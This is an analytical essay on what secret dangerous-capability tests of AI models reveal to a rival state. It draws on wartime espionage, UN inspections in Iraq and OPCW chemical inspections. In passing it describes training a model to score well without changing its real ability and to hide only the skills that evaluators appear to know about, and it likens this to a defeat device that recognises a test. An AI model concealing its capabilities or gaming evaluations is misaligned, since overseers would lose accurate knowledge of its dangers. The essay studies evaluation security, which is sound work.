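# What a dangerous-capability test suite reveals to the rival state being tested

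## What test items can reveal about the state that wrote them

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the idea, says testers should establish how capable a model is of extreme harm and, separately, whether it is inclined to use that capability. Developers now run such tests on their own models before release, and many also let outside evaluators test them.

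The problem is harder when the evaluator is a government and the model belongs to a rival. Here, the evaluating state is the one that writes and submits the tests, and the tested state is the one whose model (or whose company's model) takes them. Anyone in the tested state who manages to read the questions may learn what the evaluating state fears, what it already knows and how well it tests. No public record shows one rival state submitting secret tests to another, so the evidence has to come from cases that share only part of the problem. Wartime espionage is a good place to start because intelligence officers regularly read the enemy's questions.

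### A list of questions about Hawaii

In August 1941 Dusko Popov, a Yugoslav, left Lisbon for the United States with a list of questions from the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. The Abwehr had shrunk the text to dots the size of full stops. It had recruited Popov in 1940, but he reported this to the British embassy in Belgrade and from then on worked for the British as a double agent, according to *Dusko Popov, codename Tricycle*, a National Archives catalogue entry for his British security file. The Germans trusted him enough to want him to build a new spy network in America.

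The list filled about three typed sheets, and about a third of it dealt with Hawaii. The Abwehr wanted sketches of named airfields showing hangars, workshops, bomb stores and fuel depots. At Pearl Harbor it wanted the layout of the piers, the dry docks and the submarine station, the number of anchorages, the progress of dredging at the entrance and the depth of the water.

John Masterman, an Oxford don on the committee that supervised Britain's double agents, wrote its history in 1945. In that history, published as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972), he argued that the questions about Hawaii on Popov's list were specific, whereas the others were more or less general or statistical. He thought it fair to deduce that Pearl Harbor would be attacked first if the United States entered the war, and that plans for the attack were well advanced by August 1941.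 The British had the list by 19 August, and Masterman conceded that they "ought to have stressed its importance more than we did".

That reading has persisted. The National Archives credit Popov with early hints of the Japanese attack. The CIA's *Into the Lions Mouth*, a review of Larry Loftis's book about Popov, says that he told American officials about German and Japanese interest in the harbour four months before the attack, but that no warning of it reached the military. A correspondent of The New York Review of Books relied on Masterman to argue that the FBI was to blame, rather than Roosevelt and the admirals.

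Others doubt that the list pointed to an attack at all. Spotter Up's *Intelligence Failures Before Pearl Harbor*, a popular account and not a strong source, argues that Popov had no specific warning to give, that the Germans themselves did not know of Japan's plans, and that MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, did not treat the list as evidence of an imminent operation. Historians discussed the affair in the *American Historical Review*, first in Bratzel and Rout's *Pearl Harbor, Microdots, and J. Edgar Hoover* (1982) and then in an exchange of letters, Young, Bratzel and colleagues' *Once More* (1983).

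Masterman's own book gives further grounds for doubt. By his count, the Abwehr asked its agents in Britain about 288 individual aerodromes, air force stations and bombing ranges and about 354 factories and firms, sometimes requesting sketches, so it routinely asked precise questions about named sites. The rest of the American list was also somewhat less general than he claimed, since it asked about the location and capacity of individual air training schools in Canada and the construction of anti-torpedo nets. Germany had its own reasons to ask about nets. Its submarines were firing torpedoes at British shipping throughout 1941, and the Admiralty had started feeding the Abwehr false information about nets that June. The question about nets therefore need not point to the Japanese torpedo attack on Pearl Harbor, even alongside the question about the depth of the water. The list still gives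 Hawaii a page and Florida only a line, which shows that somebody had a special interest in Pearl Harbor. But it doesn't show who had that interest or why, and Masterman drew his conclusion when everybody already knew what had happened.

### The parts of a test suite, and who might read them

A test item is one question or task, with its grading rule and any software environment it needs. In biology or chemistry, an item may be a written question that an expert would find hard. In cyber offense, it may be a task that requires the model to break into a simulated network. The test suite is the full set of items, graders, environments and pass marks. Evaluators also need elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance, because a dangerous model can look harmless if it refuses to answer or works from a clumsy prompt.

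Unless the developer has published the model's parameters, evaluators have to send the test items to machines they don't control, and the model's owner is the most likely to read them. Outside evaluators commonly reach a proprietary model through an interface that its owner hosts, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have only the owner's word that nobody is logging what they send. Some developers offer to retain no data from certain customers, but it is unclear whether they extend this to outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify that they comply.

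Developers also have legitimate reasons to monitor tests, since they want to be sure that evaluators stay within the agreed bounds. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists audit trails among the ordinary safeguards a developer might adopt. These trails show who connected to a server, which files they accessed and what operations they performed. They protect the model, but they also record the test, and a government that can compel the developer to hand them over can read them too.

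The operator of the hardware might also read the suite. If the two sides run the test in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, a flaw in the enclave would expose the suite to that operator. Officials may also have the right to see the suite. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a 2023 proposal by Andrew Trask and others for auditing private models requires the model's owner to view and approve all audit code. A state that regards its best models as strategic assets is unlikely to ask for less.

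How much the tested state sees depends on its access. Server logs contain the prompts and files sent to the model and its answers, but not the answer key or pass mark if the evaluators do their grading in their own country. An official who approves the code before the test begins also sees any grading rules it includes. If an enclave's security is broken, its operator sees whatever the evaluators loaded into it.

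### Priorities, knowledge and testing skill

A reader can work out the evaluating state's priorities by counting the items under each topic. British analysts did much the same with German questions, and one stated aim of the double-agent system was "to get evidence of enemy plans and intentions" from them. During the Battle of Britain, most of the Abwehr's questions about aerodromes concerned fighter stations. In 1941, when British bombers began their offensive on the Continent, the questions shifted to bomber stations. Late in the war the questions about gas warfare stopped, and Masterman took this to mean that the Germans no longer intended to use gas and were satisfied that Britain would not use it either.

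Each of these inferences depends on a change between lists. The analysts would have learned much less from a single list, and the absence of questions about gas was informative only because earlier lists had included them. A tested state that sees a new version of the suite with every new model could make the same comparisons, and might learn as much from the items that were removed as from those that stayed.

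Counting questions by topic can still mislead. In the autumn of 1941 the Abwehr asked where Britain kept its food. The answer would have been useful to an invading army, but also to planners who hoped to starve the country by blockade. The British concluded that the question was about a blockade, based partly on other questions about prices and rations and a minister's public statement that ships would have to leave convoy work. Test items have another source of error, since some topics get many items because questions on them are easy to write or because good ones have already been published.

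An item's assumptions reveal what the evaluating state thinks it knows. The Hawaii questions revealed that the Abwehr believed the army kept its ammunition reserve in a particular crater, and knew a new dry dock was under construction. In November 1944 the Germans asked another double agent where in London Lise Meitner's uranium research institute was. Meitner had lived in Sweden since 1938, so the question showed that the Germans were interested in uranium research but wrong about where she was.

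Test items can give away more than a spymaster's questions do, because a spymaster asks about what he does not know, while an examiner usually has to know the answer in order to mark it. Suppose that an item offers four methods, and the answer key marks as workable one that nobody has ever published. Anyone who reads the key learns that the evaluating state knows the method works, or at least thinks it does. Government testers face this risk in practice. Bucknall and colleagues cite the UK AI Safety Institute's statement that it works with government experts to assess the capabilities most relevant to national security, and those experts probably put some of what they know into the items. The inference is weaker where a machine can check the outcome, since evaluators do not need to know every way into a simulated network to see whether a model has broken in.

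The material around the questions shows how skilled the evaluators are at testing. A grader that searches for keywords will miss a correct answer in unusual words, and anyone who reads the grader will know what it misses. The elicitation shows how hard the evaluators try to draw out a model's ability and what methods they use, and the tested state's own laboratories might want to copy some of those methods. The pass mark shows the level at which the evaluating state starts to worry. The questions may even show who wrote them. The British noticed that agents of the same German station received similar questions. Hamburg wanted daily weather reports and air force matters, Oslo was interested in sabotage and general conditions, and Berlin asked about politics and organisation. A suite written by several agencies could show similar differences between its parts.

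### Intelligence value, training to the test and hazardous knowledge

The intelligence value of the tests is everything the tested state learns about the evaluating state in these ways. A leak also does other damage. It allows training to the test, which means using knowledge of the items to change a model's score without changing the capability being measured. Some items also contain hazardous knowledge, which a leak could spread to people who would misuse it.

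The British used German questions both as intelligence and as an opportunity for deception. In the autumn of 1940 the Abwehr asked about defences in the south-east and east of England, which the British took as a sign that the Germans were contemplating an invasion. They then had their double agents exaggerate the strength of the defences wherever possible, to discourage the attempt. Giving false answers to a question after guessing its purpose is the closest parallel in this story to training to the test, because it improved the reported defences without changing the real ones.

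Published reasons for keeping evaluation items secret mostly concern cheating and hazard, and none of the arguments discussed here depends on what an item reveals about its author. Bucknall and colleagues would protect the items for two reasons. If the model's owner records them, they may end up in the training data, after which a good score no longer shows a general ability. In fields such as cybersecurity, the items may also contain sensitive and potentially harmful information. Bucknall and colleagues would also keep methods and metrics private where necessary. They recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. Shevlane and colleagues had a related worry when they urged developers to fix the cause of a bad result, not just make superficial changes to how the model scores.

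Disclosing a test item can cause one kind of loss without the others. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one because the model was available only through the company's interface. The puzzles hold no state secrets, and the only worry was contamination. An item about a weapons technique that the tested state has known for years would spread no hazardous knowledge to that state's scientists, but their government might learn from it that the evaluating state knows the technique too, which could be very valuable information.

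Evaluators can counter training to the test by replacing old items with new ones, but this doesn't erase what a rival has already learned from the old items about the state that wrote them. New items on the same subjects would only confirm it. Releasing the items after the last test would therefore leave the score valid but could still reveal the evaluating state's secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues quote one argument for letting the owner see the tests. After an audit by ARC (now METR, a testing organisation), Anthropic staff said they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the auditors could get most of the same benefit from better access to the model and information about it. They also suggest keeping evaluations private if they depend on national-security information and making less sensitive ones more open.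 The case for collaboration is weaker still between rivals, since the owner's government may not want the auditors to succeed.

Testing also exposes the model's developer to risk. To get a reliable result, evaluators want a version of the model without its safeguards, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, and perhaps the ability to train it further. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could work out details of the model's architecture from the probabilities, learn how to get round its safety filters, or, if they were malicious, use the unguarded version to help with a cyberattack. That last risk is easy to imagine when the evaluator is a foreign government.

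Bucknall and colleagues express the conflict in set notation. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> be what the model's owner and the evaluator each want to keep private, and let *R*<sub>M</sub> and *R*<sub>E</sub> be what each requires from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when each side needs something that the other wants to hide, so that *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty. The unguarded model falls in the first overlap. The owner may have no need to read the test items themselves, but they fall in the second overlap because the owner wants assurance about what the evaluators are doing, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the tests.

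### How much one item gives away

Suppose the tested state wonders whether the evaluating state knows that a certain technique works. Before seeing the suite, it puts the probability at 10%. It guesses that an evaluator who knows would include an item on the technique 60% of the time, and that one who does not would include one 5% of the time, out of general curiosity or by luck.

Now imagine 1,000 evaluating states that fit this description. Of the 100 that know, 60 include the item. Of the 900 that do not know, 45 include it. The item therefore appears in 105 suites, and in 60 of them the author knows. This is Bayes' rule, where K stands for "the evaluator knows":

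P(K | item) = (0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 57%

If the item does not appear, the tested state is looking at one of the other 895 suites. The author knows in 40 of these, or about 4.5%. The item's presence therefore raises the estimate by about 47 points, while its absence lowers it by less than 6, because the item would probably have been missing anyway.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 60% and the 5% are guesses about how another state writes tests. The table keeps the prior at 10% and varies the guesses.

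| How the evaluating state writes its items | Item appears if it knows | Item appears if it does not know | Estimate after seeing the item | Estimate after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| It rarely asks about anything it cannot confirm | 60% | 1% | 87% | 4.3% |
| It borrows freely from published literature | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6.0% |
| It strikes out nearly every item that touches a secret | 2% | 5% | 4.3% | 10.3% |

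In the last row, the item is evidence of ignorance, because an evaluator who knew would have removed it. A reader unaware of that rule would keep using the first row and assign a 57% probability to something that deserves about 4%. The dispute over Popov's list has the same form. Masterman's deduction holds only if detailed questions about a harbour are rare when nobody is planning to attack it, but the Abwehr asked about hundreds of British airfields and factories, which suggests that such questions were not so rare.

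Several items on one technique are harder to interpret because they may not be independent. If a second item were independent of the first and had the same probabilities, it would raise the estimate from 57% to 94%. But the same expert may have written both from the same briefing, in which case the second adds almost nothing, and the reader has no good way to tell. An answer key pushes the calculation towards the second row, because an evaluator who knows nothing may well ask about a technique but is less likely to mark it as the one that works.

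The evaluating state cannot calculate how much an item would reveal before deciding whether to send it, because it knows its own habits but not the tested state's prior. With the probabilities in the first row, a tested state that began at 1% would end at 11%, and one that began at 30%, perhaps because it had a spy or an intercepted message, would end at 84%. The cautious course is to remove every item that draws on secret knowledge, but then the suite no longer tests the model for the techniques that only the evaluating state knows to look for.

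## Weapons inspections in Iraq: what inspectors' questions gave away

United Nations inspectors faced much the same choice in Iraq in the 1990s. They needed information from foreign intelligence services to search well, but every well-aimed search showed Iraq some of what those services knew. Iraq studied the inspectors' questions closely, and several of the people involved wrote about it.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme, and the Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. Iraq had to declare what it had, and the inspectors had to check the declarations. They had the right to visit any site without notice, but this was of little use unless they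 knew where to go.

### What governments gave the inspectors

Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, described in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* how the inspectors got their information. The commission sent copies of Iraq's first declarations to about 60 governments for comment, and some replied with intelligence on sites that Iraq had left out. A few governments later shared satellite photographs, defectors' reports and descriptions of the typical signs of secret weapons work. Their intelligence officials had worried at first about exposing sources and methods, but several countries decided that the inspectors were the only way to get rid of Iraq's remaining weapons.

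Because the sharpness of the satellite pictures was secret, only the chairman's office and the chief inspectors could see them, and UNSCOM's analysts could not keep copies. The United States then lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane, whose film the analysts could keep. But UNSCOM had to tell the American government before each flight which places it wanted to photograph, so the American government knew what the inspectors were interested in.

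The most famous success came in June 1991. American analysts had seen large saucer-shaped objects in pictures of Iraq but could not work out what they were. A human source gave the IAEA information that helped identify them as calutrons, electromagnets that enrich uranium by a method most Western analysts had forgotten. When Iraq tried to truck some of them away, UNSCOM's headquarters used American satellite intelligence to follow the trucks and told the inspectors where to go. The inspectors arrived just as the trucks were leaving, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over their heads.

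The inspectors had not explained how they found the trucks, but their arrival at the right gate at the right moment gave the Iraqis a strong hint. By August 1992, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992) had described an American spy satellite filming giant discs in the Iraqi desert.

Iraq already knew a good deal about American satellites because the United States had shared satellite pictures to help it in the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. According to Tucker, Iraqi officers learned from the pictures how much the satellites could see and how analysts interpreted the images. Iraq then spent heavily to disguise its weapons plants, which made them harder for the Americans to find years later. The main calutron plant had no security fence and drew its electricity through an underground cable, so it looked unimportant from above.

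### How Iraq read the questions

Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the inspectors knew and then wrote their declarations to match. When the inspectors proved that an undeclared site existed, Iraq admitted part of the truth and called the admission complete. Tucker noticed that the declarations increasingly resembled Western intelligence assessments, because Iraq was telling the inspectors what they already knew. Each confrontation therefore showed Iraq which of its secrets were still safe. The inspectors eventually stopped revealing everything they knew, to make it harder for Iraq to tailor its declarations.

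Sometimes a revealing question was worth asking. Western suppliers had told UNSCOM that Iraq imported nearly 39 tons of material for growing bacteria in 1988, and the inspectors could account for only 22 tons. Asking about the other 17 tons showed Iraq that the inspectors had suppliers' records. The Iraqis answered that the material had gone to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots. But the country's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the answer was implausible and strengthened the inspectors' suspicions.

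Requests for documents could do more harm, because Iraq could remove them before letting inspectors in. In July 1992 UNSCOM asked to search the Agriculture Ministry because of an intelligence tip that it held missile documents. The request showed Iraq that someone knew, or thought they knew, where the documents were, and Iraq refused entry for 17 days, which was plenty of time to move them. After an 18-hour standoff at another ministry in 1996, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, admitted that any incriminating papers had probably been destroyed.

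Vague questions gave less away but also drew out less information. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, found that inspectors had often asked vague questions in interviews, hoping for a revealing answer, without success. It concluded that interviewers needed a thorough knowledge of the subject and an exact plan of questions, though an interviewer who prepares that well will usually also reveal what he has prepared for.

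Unusual visits gave away more than routine ones. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, only 88 of which were new to the inspectors. A return to a familiar factory suggested very little, just as one question about a British airfield meant little when the Abwehr had asked about hundreds. A surprise visit to a building that Iraq had never declared was much stronger evidence of a tip. Such a visit could also reveal something to the inspectors, since Iraqi escorts tended to be friendly at declared sites and hostile at those they wanted to hide.

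The inspectors could keep some of their questions secret. UNMOVIC's computer specialists copied files at Iraqi sites and searched them for key words back at their Baghdad headquarters, which should have kept the list of words from the Iraqis. This is similar to marking an AI model's answers in the evaluator's own country. Cameras were harder to conceal, and UNMOVIC found that Iraq often stopped using a machine when inspectors pointed a camera at it.

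In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove the country still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM objected in a review of its work, arguing that Iraq had the duty to disclose and the inspectors only the duty to verify. The Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors to the UN asked for the review to be circulated to the Security Council in *Letter Dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999). Accepting Iraq's demand would also have exposed the inspectors' sources, because they would have had to show their evidence to sustain any accusation.

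### Learning the plans in advance

Iraq spied on the inspectors, so it did not have to rely on interpreting their questions. Tucker reports that its agents bugged hotel rooms, conference rooms and offices, tapped telephones and listened to the inspectors' radio traffic. They also placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad organisation. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and met UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus. According to a *Der Spiegel* account that Tucker cites, Kamel recognised Ekeus's interpreter as one of his own agents and refused to speak in front of him.

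Duelfer told the Washington File (2002), an American government news service, that Iraq's main aim had been to understand how the inspectors worked and to "calibrate their responses". The Iraqis compiled profiles of the inspectors and their expertise and tracked their travel long before they reached Iraq. If a team was full of missile engineers, for example, Iraq could guess the subject of the inspection before anyone had asked a question.

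Flights were a particular problem because Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice to stand down its air defences. The inspectors tried to hide the target by declaring a large block of airspace. Tucker thought this still gave the Iraqis useful clues, especially if they were worried about a particular secret site inside the block. If they knew that only one building there mattered, they didn't have to guess which one the inspectors wanted.

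After 1992 the surprise inspections kept finding nothing. Tucker blames Iraqi spying for part of this, and says that some sites had been swept clean as if the Iraqis expected inspectors. But Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, and an empty building looks much the same whether it was cleared the night before or never used. The spying certainly happened, but it is hard to say how many of the failures it caused. UNSCOM's own review gives a simpler reason for its mistaken conclusions before 1995: it had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value.

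UNSCOM responded by creating secure rooms, restricting its reports and giving inspectors radio call signs in place of names. A member state supplied the encryption. UNMOVIC acknowledged that some countries could have broken it, at considerable cost, but thought it essential only to keep Iraq from reading the messages. An evaluating state whose rival has some of the world's best codebreakers would need stronger encryption.

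### When inspectors help the spies

Iraq had grounds for its complaint that the inspectors were spying on it. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that the CIA, Britain's MI6 and Israel's Mossad had run covert operations with the inspection teams. Former inspectors told the paper that American and British forces used some of the intercepted communications to find Saddam Hussein's suspected hideouts for the air strikes of December 1998. The Institute for Public Accuracy, an advocacy group, quotes a January 1999 *Washington Post* report about Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General. According to his confidants, he believed he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect eavesdropping intelligence for American efforts to undermine the regime.

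These accounts rest largely on former inspectors and unnamed confidants, and Iraq had an obvious interest in believing the worst. *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, a hostile account, cites 434 U-2 sorties as evidence, although the U-2 was there to photograph Iraq. Still, UNMOVIC itself accepted that UNSCOM's closeness to some governments had created a strong perception that UNSCOM was compromised. Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying, barred its American staff and in October 1998 stopped cooperating altogether, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

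A tested state might likewise suspect a rival's evaluators of passing information to their intelligence services, and a promise not to do so would be hard to check.

### What governments held back in 2002 and 2003

UNMOVIC tried to repair this reputation by accepting intelligence from governments without giving any in return. Its chairman, Hans Blix, told the Los Angeles Times that his inspectors were "not an espionage service". Only he and one dedicated office could receive the intelligence, and UNMOVIC bought commercial satellite images to depend less on those from governments.

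Governments like to hear whether their information was any good, and UNMOVIC conceded that the one-way rule may have discouraged some of them from sharing it. UNMOVIC could not tell how much they withheld for this reason and how much because they feared a leak. The Congressional Research Service (2003) also warned that the new rules on sharing intelligence might hinder inspections.

Inspections resumed in late November 2002. Dawn reported on 22 December that the United States had started to share sensitive intelligence with the inspectors. Blix had said he most wanted the locations of the sites where governments were convinced Iraq kept weapons. According to an American account from January 2003, which CNN (2003) transcribed, the help included suspected sites, the names of people worth interviewing and support against Iraqi attempts to penetrate the inspectorate.

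In February and March 2003, the CIA's director, George Tenet, assured Congress that the agency had briefed the inspectors on all its high- and medium-priority sites. Senator Carl Levin showed that this was untrue in a speech to the Senate, *Flawed Intelligence Assessments* (2004). He had spent a year pressing the CIA to declassify the figures, which it did in a letter of January 2004. The totals in the last row are sums of the CIA's figures.

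| Priority of suspect site | Sites on the CIA's list | Sites on which it shared information | Sites on which it shared a full briefing package |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 37 | 33 | 21 |
| Medium | 68 | 51 | 30 |
| Both | 105 | 84 | 51 |

The CIA had therefore shared nothing on 21 of the 105 sites. It said it had chosen the sites most likely to produce something, and that the UN already knew about many of the others. Levin suspected a political motive, since admitting the gap would have made it harder to end the inspections and go to war, though he called this speculation. Neither the CIA nor Levin attributed the gap to a need to protect sources, so the gap is weak evidence that fear of exposure kept the CIA quiet.

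The inspectors probably would not have found weapons at the withheld sites. The Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'* reported that inspectors had visited 13 sites identified by American and British intelligence and seen no signs of revived weapons work. By 2007 UNMOVIC believed that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate. But the inspectors lost the chance to check more of the CIA's claims before the war, and perhaps to show that those claims were wrong.

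### The disclosure dilemma

A government that knows about a secret weapons programme can expose the danger or stay silent to protect its sources and advantages. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that the need to protect these often keeps states silent about violations they would like to reveal, and that international bodies can help if they can keep secrets.

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, a draft chapter for their later book, Carnegie and Carson argue that a state gains "incrimination benefits" from disclosing intelligence about a violation, such as pressure on the violator. It also faces "adaptation costs", because others change their behaviour once they learn what the state knows or how it found out. The state faces a dilemma only when both are substantial. If the target cannot afford to move its programme, or already knows about the satellite overhead, the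 adaptation costs are small.

Their best-known example is the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1962 the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won support for President Kennedy and put pressure on the Soviet Union. The following March a CIA memorandum complained that American intelligence had revealed so much about its work that the Soviets would know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978, by contrast, the United States did not publish clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme.

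A trusted body could change a government's decision about whether to share evidence of a violation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exposing the violation is worth 10 to the government and losing its source would be a loss of 15. If it has to tell everybody, it will stay silent. Now suppose it can tell an inspectorate in confidence, with a benefit of 8 and a 20% chance of losing the source. The expected loss is 0.2 × 15 = 3, so sharing is worthwhile. The organisation is useful here because it keeps the information secret, whereas scholars usually value international organisations for spreading information.

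Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on newly collected data about intelligence disclosures and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to a published summary of their article, strengthening the IAEA's ability to protect intelligence led member states to share more, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. They make the same case in *Nuclear Proliferation*, a chapter of their book (Carnegie and Carson 2020). The book also applies the theory to war crimes tribunals, trade disputes and foreign investment, using statistics, interviews and archives.

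The Washington Institute credited part of UNSCOM's success to its proven ability to handle governments' information in confidence. Yet Iraqi spies were inside UNSCOM's Baghdad organisation during the same years. Perhaps the most important intelligence stayed in New York, or perhaps governments trusted UNSCOM more than they should have.

Tucker also offers another explanation, that governments shared information because they badly wanted Iraq disarmed and had no other way to do it. A government might tell a leaky inspectorate a great deal if it cared enough about the result. Any study of the IAEA has to separate this motive from the effect of better secrecy, because a proliferation scare can lead governments both to share more and to strengthen the agency. The fall in undeclared facilities is also hard to interpret, since researchers can count only those eventually found.

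A state's silence about a violation doesn't by itself show that it was protecting its spies, because it may have other reasons to keep quiet. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken international rules by showing how common cheating is and making it look more threatening to other states. A confidential body could help with this problem too. Another drawback of such a body, acknowledged in the draft chapter, is that states choose what to hand over and so quietly influence whom it investigates.

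The most important objection for testing is that an inspectorate has to act on what it learns. It can keep a satellite photograph secret, but once its inspectors visit the building in the photograph, the inspected state can see where they have gone. In the invented example, if the visit raised the chance of losing the source to 60%, the expected loss would be 9 against a benefit of 8, and the government would go back to saying nothing. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, acknowledges that sharing intelligence creates risks for both agencies and inspectorates, but considers it critical to effective verification.

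### From suspect sites to test items

A narrowly targeted test item resembles a surprise visit to an undeclared building. Each suggests to the other side that somebody knows where to look, and gives it a reason to fix only what has been searched. A tested state that followed Iraq's example would train its model to hide only the skills the evaluators seemed to know about.

The inspectors could name a building without explaining how they had found it. Iraq then had to guess whether the tip came from a satellite, a defector or a supplier, and the inspectors could encourage the wrong guess. Their questions were also about Iraq's own secrets. The Iraqis already knew how their calutrons worked, so questions about them could reveal only that foreigners knew about them too. By contrast, a test item on an unpublished technique may contain the technique itself, which the tested state may never have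 heard of. A trusted international body could keep such an item secret until the day of the test, but would then have to give it to a model that might be running on the rival's computers.

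## Chemical weapons control: testing only for what both sides have listed

Rival states can avoid revealing their secret questions by testing only for things that both have agreed to name. They have checked each other's chemical industries this way since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose members include the United States, Russia and China, runs the inspections. Its routine inspections start from what each country declares about its own factories, whereas the inspectors in Iraq had depended on tips from foreign intelligence services.

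### A public list and a shared database

The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. Inspectors still have to know what to look for, so an annex lists chemicals in three schedules. According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), Schedule 1 contains chemicals that countries have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no other use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry uses in large quantities. Companies must declare activities that exceed certain thresholds, and OPCW inspectors visit to check the declarations.

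Some visits also include sampling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American companies, describes the procedure. The factory's own staff take the sample if possible, while inspectors and American officials watch. The inspectors then put it through an instrument that separates the mixture and records a pattern of masses, called a spectrum, for each component. Software compares each spectrum with the OPCW's database and counts a chemical as identified if the match is better than 80%.

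In its "blinded" mode the software displays only these matches, so the inspectors don't see the company's other chemicals, which may be trade secrets. The factory knows in advance what the software will look for. Blum and Mamidanna (2014), in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, note that the database is open to all member states. The American bulletin includes an offer to help companies install it and check their own samples before an inspection.

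### Why a listed chemical gives little away

Suppose a state wonders whether a rival has secret knowledge of a certain nerve agent, and puts the probability at 10%. It then sees OPCW inspectors test for that agent. In the earlier example of a secret test suite, an item on a technique was strong evidence because an evaluator who knew about the technique was 12 times as likely to include it. But if the nerve agent is in the shared database, the inspectors will test for it whatever the rival knows. Both probabilities are 100%, and Bayes' rule gives:

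P(K | item) = (1.00 × 0.10) / (1.00 × 0.10 + 1.00 × 0.90) = 10%

The estimate does not change. A chemical's absence from the database also reveals nothing about any one rival, because it shows only that the members have not agreed to add it.

The calculation assumes that inspectors do not choose their tests to follow up a secret tip. American officials once asked for a change that would have weakened this assumption. After inspectors took a sample at an American factory in November 2007, the officials wanted future requests to be justified by the risks of the particular site, according to a leaked cable reprinted in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008). The OPCW's staff answered that the treaty called for sampling at Schedule 2 sites and that they needed no other reason. The Americans were objecting to the intrusion, but the OPCW's position also protects secrets, because inspectors who had to explain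 their suspicions before taking a sample would reveal them to the factory.

The OPCW samples only occasionally, so its choice of factory could still suggest that somebody has passed on a tip. The UK government says that the OPCW uses algorithms to decide how often to inspect each site, and that these take account of the site's declared activities and any previous inspection. A visit is therefore only weak evidence of a tip.

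Governments are more likely to reveal secrets while they are negotiating the list, because proposing a chemical shows that a government knows about it. A government can hide its exact interest by proposing a whole family of chemicals. Some entries are extremely broad, and Blum and Mamidanna mention one in Schedule 2 that covers an infinite number of chemicals.

The database can't be as vague, because the software needs a spectrum for each chemical. According to an OPCW poster, the organisation's laboratory and its partner laboratories produce these data, outside experts validate them, and the Executive Council approves them. A national laboratory that contributed the spectrum of an obscure nerve agent would presumably reveal that its chemists had handled that agent or something very like it.

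### How rival laboratories sit the same exam

If tests at the factory leave doubt, the OPCW can send samples to at least two outside laboratories. Any member state may nominate a laboratory. The OPCW's *Verification* (2015), a report by its scientific advisers, counted 21 approved laboratories in 17 countries, including China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eight of the 21 were under suspension because they had done badly in recent tests.

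The laboratories qualify through proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents they don't know. For each test, one laboratory prepares samples of materials such as soil and water and adds a few chemicals. The others usually have 15 days to identify the chemicals. A laboratory that finds every chemical and makes no reporting errors gets an A, and one that misses a single chemical gets a B. To keep its approval, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its last three tests. It fails a test if it reports a chemical that isn't there, because a false alarm in a real case could amount to accusing a country of breaking the treaty.

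The OPCW (2026) also requires laboratories to have outside accreditation and to have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2003), which designs American nuclear weapons, called the three tests it had to pass "grueling". Some of the added chemicals are not in any database, so the chemists must work out what they are.

The laboratories know which chemicals they could be tested on, but not which ones are in the samples. All 37 tests up to 2015 used only scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. An American and a Russian laboratory can therefore take the same test without either country learning which unscheduled poisons the other worries about. A laboratory's results do reveal how good its chemists are, particularly if it fails.

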